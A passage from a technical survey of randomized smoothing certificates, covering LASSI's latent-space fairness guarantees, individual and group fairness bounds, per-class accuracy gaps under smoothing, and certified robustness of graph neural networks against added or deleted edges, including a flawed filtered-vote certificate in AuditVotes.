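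The proof holds for any invertible model and any vector a, so it does not depend on the quality of Glow's images. It holds even if the decoded faces look nothing like the same person with another skin tone. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a human may see two people as similar even though one lies outside the other's segment. The certificate does not cover such a pair.

CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones, so the test of this gap used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. It contains every object at 15 orientations with everything else unchanged, so the true similarity sets are known. The model had to name the object's colour regardless of orientation, but the training data linked the two, which encouraged it to use orientation as a clue.

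Ordinary training gave 32% accuracy and no certificates, and 69.3% of the 300 test objects received different answers at different orientations. LASSI reached 100% accuracy and certified 81.3%. Only one object (0.3%) received inconsistent answers, and LASSI had not certified it at any orientation.

No certificate was wrong, but the test was unlikely to expose a wrong one. LASSI was inconsistent on only one object, so it could have wrongly certified at most one, and the ordinary model had no certificates to check. The scenes are also much simpler than faces, and the attribute vectors came from exact labels.

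In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on faces. They used an image editor unrelated to Glow to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs, and kept the 230 edits that enough human annotators judged correct. They then measured how often a blond-hair classifier changed its answer between the original and the edited photograph. An ordinary classifier changed its answer for 10.3% of the pairs and LASSI for 9.7%, a difference of about one pair. LASSI's accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary classifier.

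These results do not contradict the certificates, because an edited photograph need not lie on the Glow segment. Sex also affects more of the face than skin tone does, and Peychev and colleagues had chosen not to use it as an attribute. But the comparison indicates that training on Glow's version of a change may give little protection against another realistic version of the same change.

### Attribute vectors carry correlated traits

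Subtracting one average from another captures every difference between the two groups, including ones the regulator did not intend. In CelebA, most people with blond hair are women, so the vector for blond hair may also make a face look more feminine. If so, the people in the similarity set no longer differ only in hair colour.

The fairness requirement can become too strict when the vector for one attribute also changes another. Heavy makeup and earrings often occur together in CelebA, so the makeup vector may also add earrings. An earring classifier would then have to ignore earrings to obtain a certificate. When Peychev and colleagues increased the weight of the adversarial loss for this pair of attributes, LASSI certified 98.7% of the images, but its accuracy was 82.3%, only four points better than always answering "no earrings".

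Yuan and colleagues also certify segments in latent space, but without smoothing. Their certificates have a formal independence condition, which requires that moving along one direction leave all other traits unchanged. *CAD-VAE* (2025) describes a generative model designed to separate correlated sensitive and target traits in faces, but provides only experiments, not certificates, to support it.

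### Individual fairness does not imply group fairness

Statistical parity, a form of group fairness, requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees approximate parity only if the two groups are close under the chosen distance, meaning that one could pair their members so that partners are similar on average. They also warn that parity alone can hide unfair treatment. A company could meet it by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a disadvantaged group, for example to justify discriminating against the group later.

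Suppose a face classifier relies on hair length. If we edit a man's jawline and beard but leave his hair unchanged, the classifier treats both versions alike. But if women in the data have longer hair on average, it still gives women and men different results overall.

Jung and colleagues observed this effect. The best existing method for making answers consistent on edited faces reduced inconsistent answers from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest gap between women and men with the same true hair colour grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. The model had come to rely more on hair length, since changing only the hair length altered 20% of its answers, up from 15%. LASSI, by contrast, narrowed the gap to 32 points but barely improved consistency.

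Separate certificates exist for group fairness. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) limits the gap between groups for any classifier trained on its representations, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) pursues the same aim. Such a guarantee holds even if the consumer wants to discriminate. LASSI's producer guarantees only the distance d_cs, so a consumer could still place a decision boundary between two similar people. LASSI's fairness guarantee therefore depends on the consumer running steps 3 and 4 for its own classifier.

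### Later work

Research since LASSI has mostly developed LASSI's components separately. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a search through a generative model's latent space for pairs of faces that differ in gender and that a classifier labels differently. In one hour, the search found about 5,000 such pairs among 50,000 test cases for a smile classifier trained on CelebA. As with adversarial attacks, failing to find any would not have proved the classifier fair.

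*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies Gaussian smoothing in latent space to measure robustness instead of fairness. Ordinary bird classifiers generally had larger certified radii than ones that first predict concepts people can understand.

In November 2026, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* replaced the named attribute with directions found automatically. For each photograph, the method finds the 500 nearest training images and adds the most noise along the directions in which they vary most. On the CelebA smiling task at σ = 0.5, it certified the correct answer for 92% of 100 photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary Gaussian noise. But the same σ means different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the percentages refer to perturbation sets of different sizes and shapes. The guarantee also has the same weakness as UCAN's per-image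 version, because it keeps the noise chosen for the original photograph. LASSI avoids this problem by using the same attribute vector and noise level for everyone.

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) aims to guarantee fairness for every possible input in tabular data. It calls earlier guarantees local because they cover only a region around a given person, as LASSI's do. Training starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair, and each update preserves that property. Checking models after training had been less successful. In one study the paper cites, a verifier proved 19 of 25 classifiers unfair and could not decide on the other six. The method needs the sensitive attribute as a separate input, which a photograph does not provide.

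## What other fairness guarantees does smoothing give, and does it treat all classes equally?

LASSI certifies one person at a time, and people close to the decision boundary get no certificate. Other methods use noise to obtain guarantees for every pair of people, for groups, or for a model under attack. They differ in how they define fairness and in what they randomise.

### Individual fairness for every pair of people

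In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) return to the definition of Dwork and colleagues, under which a model's probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. Their smoothed model returns the vote shares themselves instead of the winning class. The distance is a weighted norm, for example

D = √(w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + …),

where δ_i is the difference between the two people in feature i, and the weight w_i sets how much that feature may matter.

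With two classes, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/√(2πw_i) to each feature i is enough to guarantee fairness under this distance for any base classifier. A vote share can change at a rate of at most 1/(√(2π)σ), or about 0.40/σ, and this choice of noise makes that limit equal to √w_i. If a regulator decides that a $10,000 difference in income may change a loan applicant's approval probability by at most 0.1, the noise on income needs a standard deviation of about $40,000. A feature that must not matter has a weight of zero and would need unlimited noise, which amounts to deleting the feature.

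For more classes and other weighted norms, Yeom and Fredrikson use a form of Laplace noise whose density is proportional to exp(−2D), where D is the weighted size of the noise. This noise gives the same guarantee, but its heavier tails produce more copies that look nothing like the original person.

The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues varies by applicant. With $40,000 of noise, an applicant with 90% of the votes for approval has a radius of about $51,000, while one with 51% has a radius of only $1,000. The limit of 10 percentage points per $10,000 applies equally to both, so it also protects borderline applicants, for whom a radius is almost useless. But it covers only the vote shares. A majority vote would approve an applicant with 51% and reject one with 49%, even though the two may be only $2,000 apart. To keep the guarantee, the bank has to use the vote shares as scores or draw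 each decision at random, using the shares as probabilities.

Sampling weakens the guarantee slightly. With two classes and 100,000 noisy copies per person, the estimated shares for a given pair differ by at most D + 0.01 with 99.98% probability.

Yeom and Fredrikson derive the weights from a model because, they argue, judging a proposed distance is easier than inventing one. For a linear regression, the tightest weighted distance uses the absolute values of the coefficients, which a regulator can read and dispute. In their experiments, they make the weights proportional to those of a logistic regression on the same data. This allows each feature roughly the influence it has in the logistic regression, including any influence that results from past discrimination.

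The measured loss of accuracy was small. On three of the four datasets, which concern income, reoffending and involvement in shootings, the ordinary neural network's accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of logistic regression's, and Gaussian smoothing kept it roughly the same. The fourth dataset, of brain recordings, is more informative because the neural network recognised epileptic seizures with 96.6% accuracy and logistic regression with only 82.2%. On this dataset, Gaussian smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points under the L1 and L2 distances. However, these figures are for majority decisions, which the guarantee does not cover. The distances were also fairly permissive. The average weight was 1, and at that weight two people who differ by one unit in a single feature may receive opposite answers with certainty.

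Zhang and Sun randomise the sensitive feature during training instead of the input at prediction time, so their method needs no noisy copies of the input once the model is in use.

### Group fairness from noisy parameters

Research on group fairness commonly uses three measures:

| Measure | What should be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | the share of all members who receive a positive decision |
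| Equal opportunity | the share of positive decisions among members whose true label is positive |
| Equalized odds | that share, and also the share of positive decisions among members whose true label is negative |

Papers report the gap between groups, so 0 is perfectly fair.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, add noise to the parameters of the model. Their method, FairSmooth, has three steps:

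1. Train a separate classifier for each group, with a penalty on the distance between the classifiers' parameters.
2. Average the parameters to obtain one shared classifier.
3. For each input, run the shared classifier with 100,000 noisy versions of its parameters and average the outputs.

They call the shared classifier fair if its output for each person is close to that of the classifier for the person's own group. With K groups, and parameters at most d apart, the two smoothed outputs differ by at most

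(K − 1)d / (√(2π)Kσ).

The average of the parameters lies at most (K − 1)d/K from any group's parameters. The slope limit of 0.40/σ applies to noise on parameters as well as inputs. The bound holds for every possible input, so it still holds if the population changes after deployment.

The certified difference was 0.0147 on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, and 0.0114 on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The measured gaps between women and men were larger, at 0.05 and 0.11 for demographic parity and 0.08 and 0.19 for equalized odds. They can be larger because the certificate covers the difference between two models on the same person, not between two groups of people. A strong enough penalty would make all the group classifiers identical and the certified difference zero, even if the shared classifier rejected every woman.

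FairSmooth's practical results are stronger evidence for it than its certificate is. On the Adult dataset, its fairness gaps were the smallest or tied for the smallest among ten methods, at 84% accuracy. Without the penalty, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.05 to 0.20, and without the noise it rose to 0.27.

### Stopping an attacker from making a graph model unfair

A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bail decisions based on a graph that links defendants with similar profiles. An attacker could make the model favour defendants of one nationality by adding links.

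The ELEGANT method smooths the yes-or-no answer to whether a model's bias over a whole test set is below a limit η. The bias can be any measure, such as the demographic parity gap. ELEGANT adds Gaussian noise to the features of the nodes an attacker might alter and randomly adds or removes links at those nodes. If "yes" is the majority answer across the noisy copies by a large enough margin, it remains the majority answer under any attack that stays within one bound on the L2 size of feature changes and another on the number of changed links.

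Because the vote does not classify anyone, ELEGANT collects the predictions from the sampled noisy graphs that passed the vote over feature noise and returns the set of predictions with the least bias. Each set has at least an even chance of having bias below η, so with ten sets, the chance that all ten exceed η is below 0.1%.

The table shows results, in per cent, for a standard graph network on three datasets. Bias is the demographic parity gap, and the last column is the share of randomly drawn test sets that ELEGANT certified.

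| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ELEGANT | Bias, ordinary | Bias, ELEGANT | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 59.6 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 3.5 | 96.3 |
| Recidivism | 90.5 | 89.6 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 96.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | 65.8 | 65.2 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 92.7 |

The high certification rates depend on the bias limit, η. In their tests under attack, Dong and colleagues set η 50% above the ordinary model's bias, so a model with a gap of 37 percentage points would have a limit of about 56 points. Such a certificate restricts how much less fair an attacker can make the model, but does not show that the model was fair to begin with. In those tests, the certificates covered attacks that changed up to four links.

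The theorem defines the feature budget as the smallest budget over every possible pattern of link noise, but ELEGANT computes it only over the patterns it samples. An unsampled pattern may have a smaller budget, so the reported figure is an estimate, not a proven limit.

### Shrinking decision regions

None of these guarantees prevents smoothing from disadvantaging a group. Suppose the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. A's share of the vote is highest at 0, where it equals the probability that the noise stays within 1 of zero, which is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. This exceeds one half only if Φ(1/σ) > 0.75, which means σ < 1/0.674 ≈ 1.48. Above that noise level, the smoothed classifier returns B for every input.

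| σ | A's share at the midpoint | Width of A's region after smoothing | Certified radius at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 1.87 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | 0 | none |

If A means "eligible for support", everyone in the eligible group loses support at σ = 1.5. But the vote shares still change slowly from person to person, so the model satisfies Yeom and Fredrikson's fairness condition for that noise level.

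In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove that every bounded decision region shrinks and eventually vanishes as σ grows. In higher dimensions this happens at a smaller σ, because the noise has a typical length of σ√d. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty. If several other classes split the remaining votes, A can win with less than half, but the two-class formula then gives no certificate.

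Unbounded regions can shrink too. A cone-shaped region keeps its shape, but its tip moves inward by a distance proportional to σ, because most noisy copies of a point near the tip fall outside the cone. With two classes, this happens to any cone narrower than a half-space, meaning its sides are less than 90 degrees from its axis. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the proof covers angles up to 83 degrees.

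If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all images lie within √d/2 of mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a class whose region lies inside this ball cannot be certified once σ exceeds about 0.71. Models trained on noisy images still give certificates at σ = 1, so their class regions must extend well beyond the range of valid images.

### Measured differences between classes

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on noisy images and measured the smoothed accuracy of each class separately.

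| σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 |

In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. The average radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07 over the same range, so a reader who looked only at that average would see steady progress.

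The geometry of smoothing explains only part of the gap between classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network without smoothing already ranged from 78% to 96% accuracy across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that smoothing gave high certified error on cats and dogs and low error on cars and ships, the same pattern as adversarial training. Some classes are therefore harder for robust models in general.

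Training on noise reduces the problem but does not remove it. Smoothing an ordinary network at σ = 0.5 left more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes with 0% accuracy and one with 98%, because the network gave nearly all noisy images the same label. Noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinking, but at high noise levels some compact classes can take over the regions of others. Using 10 noisy copies of each image per training step instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy at σ = 1 from 22% to 28%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 3%.

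The same kind of difference can occur between groups of people. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, define robustness bias as a significant difference between groups in their distance from the decision boundary. In one of their examples, a perturbation of L2 size 0.5 changed the predicted age group for a photograph of a Black woman but not for one of a white man. They found less robust subgroups, including some defined by race or gender, in almost all the cases they studied. They used adversarial attacks to find an upper bound on each person's distance from the boundary, and smoothing to find a lower bound. A difference in certified radii alone is weaker evidence of robustness bias, because a small radius may only mean that the proof is loose for that person.

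*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that the noise level σ can hardly vary between neighbouring images without losing the certificate. This makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of using less noise for compact classes.

### Training for the worst class

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead of the noise. The method starts from a confusion matrix with one column for each true class and one row for each predicted class. If the model labels 40% of cats as dogs, the entry in the cat column and dog row is 0.4. The diagonal is set to zero, so each column adds up to the error rate of its class.

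Their theorem has the form

worst-class error ≤ μλ + a term for unseen data.

Here λ is the largest singular value of the confusion matrix on the training set, with near misses also counted as errors, and μ is at most the square root of the number of classes. In simulations with random matrices, μ was close to 1. Jin, Huang and colleagues call λ the largest eigenvalue, but their algorithm computes the largest singular value, which is what the inequality requires. If the only errors are the 40% of cats labelled as dogs, the largest eigenvalue is 0, while the largest singular value is 0.4, the same as the worst-class error.

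The term for unseen data falls as the smallest class gains more training examples. But it contains an unspecified constant and the product of all the layers' stretching factors, which is very large for ordinary networks. The theorem limits only ordinary errors, not failures of certification. It therefore gives a reason to reduce λ, but not a useful guarantee for a particular model.

The training method computes the confusion matrix once per pass through the data, using 100 noise samples. It then calculates how much each entry contributes to λ and gives extra weight to training images in the entries that contribute most. If confusing cats with dogs accounts for most of λ, the images in that entry count for more in the next pass.

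Jin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 models for ten passes. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, overall and for the worst class, when fine-tuning started from models with plain noise training.

| σ | Radius | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst class, before | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 20 | 24 |
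| 0.5 | 0.25 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 2 | 4 |

In the best of these cases, the gap between overall and worst-class accuracy fell from 28 to 18 percentage points, with no loss of overall accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, the gap fell only from 21.4 to 19.6 points. The test had 50 images per class, so this smaller reduction amounts to a single image.

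On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 26% to 32% at radius 0 and from 2% to 4% at radius 0.15. Jin, Huang and colleagues chose the worst class before fine-tuning and tested the same class afterwards. Another class may have become the worst after fine-tuning, so the true improvement could be smaller.

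## How are graph classifiers certified when edges can be added or removed?

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as scientific papers connected by citations. Its adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge connects two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Graph neural networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change the predicted class of a node or a whole graph by adding or removing edges. This could hide fake news from a detector that uses a social network, for example. The methods below certify individual predictions, unlike ELEGANT, which certifies the overall fairness of a graph neural network.

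### Random flips instead of Gaussian noise

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) randomly flip entries in the graph's adjacency matrix, so that each existing edge disappears, and each missing edge appears, with probability p. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class over many of these noisy graphs. Gaussian noise suits graphs whose edges have continuous weights, but it could turn a 0 in the matrix into 0.37, which has no meaning if edges are either present or absent.

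The certificate follows the general recipe of sorting noisy inputs by likelihood ratio. Suppose an attacker changes r node pairs. The noise on all other pairs has the same distribution before and after the attack, so only the r changed pairs matter. If a noisy graph matches the altered graph on m of them and the original graph on the rest, the attack multiplies its probability by

((1 − p)/p)^(2m − r).

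All noisy graphs with the same m therefore belong to one group. The table shows the groups for p = 0.3 and r = 3.

| Changed pairs that match the altered graph (m) | Probability before the attack | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.441 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 12.70 |

If the top-class probability p_A is 0.95, the worst-case classifier returns A in all of the first two groups, which have a total probability of 0.784, and in enough of the third to add the remaining 0.166. After the attack, the probability of A is 0.027 + 0.189 + 0.166 × 2.33 = 0.60, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is safe. The same calculation gives 0.53 for four changed pairs and 0.43 for five, so the certificate covers up to four.

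Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee is tight if nothing is known about the base classifier. They compare noisy graphs over all n entries that the attacker could change, which gives up to 2n + 1 groups. The shorter calculation above, which needs only r + 1 groups for a graph of any size, comes from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020).

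Wang and colleagues tested their method on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes. With 50,000 noisy graphs per node, certified accuracy on 100 test nodes was 0.55, 0.50 and 0.49 for attacks that change up to 5, 10 and 15 edges. Both the attacker and the noise could change only the target node's own edges. At p = 0.3, the noise adds about 810 false neighbours to the target, while the average paper has four real ones.

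Certified accuracy falls so little between 5 and 15 edges because the predictions that remain certified hardly depend on the target's connections. With two classes, a prediction needs about 99.9% of the vote to be certified against 15 changes at p = 0.3. At p = 0.5, Wang and colleagues observed no fall, because the noisy entries contain no information about the real ones.

On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules in two classes, certified accuracy for whole-graph classification was 0.45 with up to ten edges changed. A classifier that always returned the more common class would reach at least 0.50 under any attack.

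### Sparse graphs and separate probabilities

If an attacker can change edges anywhere, the noise has to apply to every pair of nodes. Cora has about 3.67 million node pairs but only 5,429 edges. Flipping each pair with probability 0.01 removes about 54 real edges and adds about 36,600 false ones, which gives each node about 27 false neighbors on average. Yet this noise gives almost no protection, because class A needs 99.5% of the vote to certify the prediction against even one changed edge.

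Bojchevski and colleagues solve this by adding edges with probability p₊ and deleting them with a separate probability p₋. The certificate then has separate limits for the number of edges an attacker adds and the number they delete. A high p₋ also helps against added edges, because the noise often deletes them again. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, an edge that the attacker adds appears in 40% of the noisy graphs, compared with 99% if every pair flips with probability 0.01. A now needs only 82.5% of the vote to be safe against one added edge, although the noise adds as many false edges as before. But the noise also deletes 60% of the real edges.

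If only deletions matter, p₊ can be zero. An attack that deletes r edges can then affect only noisy graphs in which at least one of those edges would have survived. The prediction is safe if

p_A > 1 − p₋ʳ/2.

For p₋ = 0.8, this means 83.6% of the vote for 5 deleted edges, 94.6% for 10 and 99.4% for 20.

This noise depends on the input because the probability of flipping a pair of nodes varies with whether an edge connects them. Adapting the noise to the input can invalidate a certificate for images, but the proof here accounts for it by comparing the distributions that the same rule produces from the original and altered graphs. The method works for any graph neural network and also covers changes to binary node features, such as whether a word appears in a paper.

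### Different noise for different parts of a graph

Some edges matter more than others. In a molecule, for instance, a ring of atoms may decide the class. Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, divide the node pairs into groups in advance and give each group its own flip probability. The certificate then covers a specified number of changes in each group.

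In one experiment, each synthetic graph has two parts of ten nodes, joined by one edge. The first part is either a ring or a fully connected cluster, which determines the graph's class, and the second part is random. With a flip probability of 0.02 in the first part and 0.45 in the second, smoothing certifies all 100 test graphs against one edge change in the first part together with any changes to the 45 node pairs in the second. With the same flip probability everywhere, it can certify the whole test set against only one edge change.

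Comparing 46 changes with one is somewhat unfair. The structure-aware noise never changes the 100 pairs of nodes between the two parts, so its certificate does not cover an attacker who adds an edge there. The uniform certificate covers one change anywhere in the graph.

The method also requires knowing which pairs matter before seeing the input. On MUTAG, Osselin and colleagues put the edges of each molecule in one group and all other pairs in a second. Their method could certify five combinations of additions and deletions that the method of Bojchevski and colleagues could not, but failed on two that the other method could certify. But these groups come from the unaltered molecule. A deployed system receives only the altered one and would form different groups, which the certificate does not cover. UCAN's per-image noise has the same weakness.

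### Intercepting messages

An attacker may instead control some nodes and change all their features, as the owner of several fake accounts could. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies predictions against this attack. The method deletes edges at random to stop false information from spreading, but it does not protect against changed edges.

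Most graph neural networks work by message passing, in which each layer sends information one step along the edges, so in a two-layer network a node can influence only nodes up to two steps away. To create each noisy graph, the method deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of a node's features with probability p_a. If no message from a corrupted node reaches the target in a noisy graph, the vote from that graph cannot change.

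Let Δ be the probability that at least one such message gets through. Each class's share changes by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ. Suppose p_d = 0.3 and p_a = 0.8, and the attacker controls one node two steps from the target. If only one path connects them, both edges survive with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and the node's features remain visible with probability 0.2, so Δ = 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 and A needs a lead of about 20 percentage points. If three separate paths connect them, Δ rises to 0.17 and the required lead rises to about 35 points.

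The method's guarantees are stronger against distant nodes and in sparse graphs, and they do not depend on how many features each node has. It also needs fewer samples. On Cora-ML, a related citation graph with 2,810 papers, Scholten and colleagues needed 2,000 samples and 17 seconds. They report that the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, which certifies against a different attack, uses a million samples and takes up to 25 minutes.

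These gains depend on the model being a message-passing network and on the paths in the graph being known. An attacker who could also insert edges could create any number of new paths. The method can also cover only a limited number of corrupted nodes, even with a unanimous vote. If it hides only features, with p_a = 0.85, five corrupted nodes are all hidden just 44% of the time, so it can certify at most four.

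### Repairing noisy graphs

The method of Bojchevski and colleagues still needs a high p₊ to certify many added edges. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, a noisy version of Cora-ML has about 788,000 false edges and 3,200 real ones, so a base classifier can get little useful information from the graph.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repairs each noisy graph before classifying it, much as a denoiser cleans a noisy image. It first calculates how similar the features of each pair of nodes are. When the nodes are papers, the simplest measure divides the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in either. If papers with 30 and 20 distinct words share 10, their similarity is 10/40 = 0.25. Another version, SimAug, learns from real edges which features matter most. *AuditVotes* then removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between very similar ones, using the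 known noise probabilities to determine roughly how many to remove and add.

The existing certificate applies unchanged, because the repair is part of the base classifier. The similarities need to be computed only once, and the repair adds almost no time.

The second component of AuditVotes discards a vote if the network's confidence in its prediction is below a threshold. The table gives the reported certified accuracy in per cent for attacks on 20 edges. The repair method is SimAug. The noise parameters are p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 0.8 for deletions, and p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6 for additions. Citeseer is another citation graph.

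| Attack | Dataset | Noise alone | With repair | With vote filter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edges deleted | Citeseer | 51.7 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| 20 edges deleted | Cora-ML | 48.8 | 61.4 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| 20 edges added | Citeseer | 14.7 | 70.9 | 14.7 | 72.6 |
| 20 edges added | Cora-ML | 14.0 | 71.2 | 14.0 | 71.3 |

The test nodes were not in the training graph. Scholten and colleagues point out that a model that has seen the test nodes during training can memorise their classes and ignore the edges. Such a model would look both accurate and robust.

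The large gains against added edges probably come from the node features. On Citeseer, certified accuracy with repair is 70.9% whether the attacker adds no edges or 20. The repaired graph seems to depend so little on the original edges that adding 20 more makes no difference. Relying on node features is a legitimate way to obtain a certificate, but it requires informative features that the attacker cannot alter.

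### The error of counting only retained votes

Lai and colleagues claim that their certificates remain valid with any filter that depends only on the noisy input. They calculate A's share of the retained votes and put it into the usual formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) showed that this is wrong.

The radius theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the input moves. One such event is that the noisy copy passes the filter and f returns A. A's share of the retained votes is the probability of this event divided by the probability of passing the filter, which also changes as the input moves. If a filter discards 90% of the copies and A receives 90% of the rest, the event's probability is only 0.09.

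Their counterexample has a single number as input and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, where f returns class 0, and above 1, where f returns class 1. Take the input −0.1:

- A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136.
- Class 0 therefore has 0.184/(0.184 + 0.136) = 0.576 of the retained votes.
- Putting this share into the ordinary formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.191.
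- By symmetry, the two classes tie at the input 0, and class 1 wins for every input above it. The prediction therefore changes just over 0.1 away, well inside the claimed radius.

A smaller constant in the formula would not solve the problem, because for any share below 100%, some filters put the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

The solution is to count discarded copies in the denominator. In the example, the probabilities are then 0.184 for class 0 and 0.136 for class 1, and the full radius formula gives

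½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The full formula is necessary because neither probability exceeds one half. The correction changes only the certificate, since dividing all the counts by the same number does not change which class leads. It also needs no further runs of the network.

Khilji and colleagues tested the error on the image version of AuditVotes, using its published CIFAR-10 model. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,021 similar images. The filter kept the noisy copies whose confidence was above 0.9. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct prediction and a calculated radius above 0.5.

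| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share among retained votes (invalid) | 60.1 | 44.1 |
| Discarded copies included | 32.0 | 17.5 |
| No filter | 39.2 | 24.0 |

With a valid calculation, the filter makes the certificates worse. The invalid radii also failed in practice. Khilji and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, chosen without looking at the model's answers. For 12 of them, they found an altered image inside the claimed radius that received a different smoothed prediction, and they confirmed each case with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of the original and altered images.

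The retained share is safe to use with some filters, such as one that keeps all noisy copies that fall in a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images on which a neural network is confident is generally not convex.

The case study does not cover AuditVotes' graph certificate, but that proof contains the same error. It splits A's share of the retained votes across the groups of noisy graphs, but weights each group by its probability before filtering. A small example is enough to refute the claim that any filter is safe. Suppose p = 0.3 and the attacker changes one pair. The base classifier returns A if the noisy graph matches the original on that pair and B if it does not. The filter keeps all the A votes and half of the B votes. (It could base that choice on other pairs.)

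| | A votes retained | B votes retained | A's share of retained votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.70 | 0.15 | 82% |
| After the attack | 0.30 | 0.35 | 46% |

A's share is 82%, so the AuditVotes formula gives A at least 59% after the attack and certifies the prediction, but B wins. Counting the discarded votes also gives the correct result here, which is no certificate, because A's probability may fall from 0.70 to 0.30 and B's may rise from 0.15 to 0.35.

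The figures for AuditVotes with the vote filter are therefore not proven, but those with repair alone are unaffected. Repair accounts for nearly all of the improvement for added edges, while about five percentage points of the combined result for deleted edges depend on the filter.

### Certificates without random noise

GNNCert, which Zaishuo Xia and others published in 2024, splits the graph instead of adding noise. It uses a hash function to assign every possible edge to one of T groups. An edge's group depends only on the names of its two nodes, so adding or removing one edge never moves another to a different group. The graph's edges in each group, together with all its nodes, form a subgraph, and the base classifier's prediction on each subgraph counts as one vote.

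An attacker who changes r edges can alter at most r of the T votes, so the prediction cannot change if the winning class leads by more than 2r votes, as in Levine and Feizi's defence against image patches. The certificate has no failure probability.

Lai and colleagues compared GNNCert, using 20 subgraphs, with random deletion at p₋ = 0.8 on Cora-ML, and also applied their repair step to both. The table shows certified accuracy (%) by number of changed edges.

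| Method | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 5.7 |
| GNNCert with repair | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 6.9 |
| Random deletion | 78.1 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
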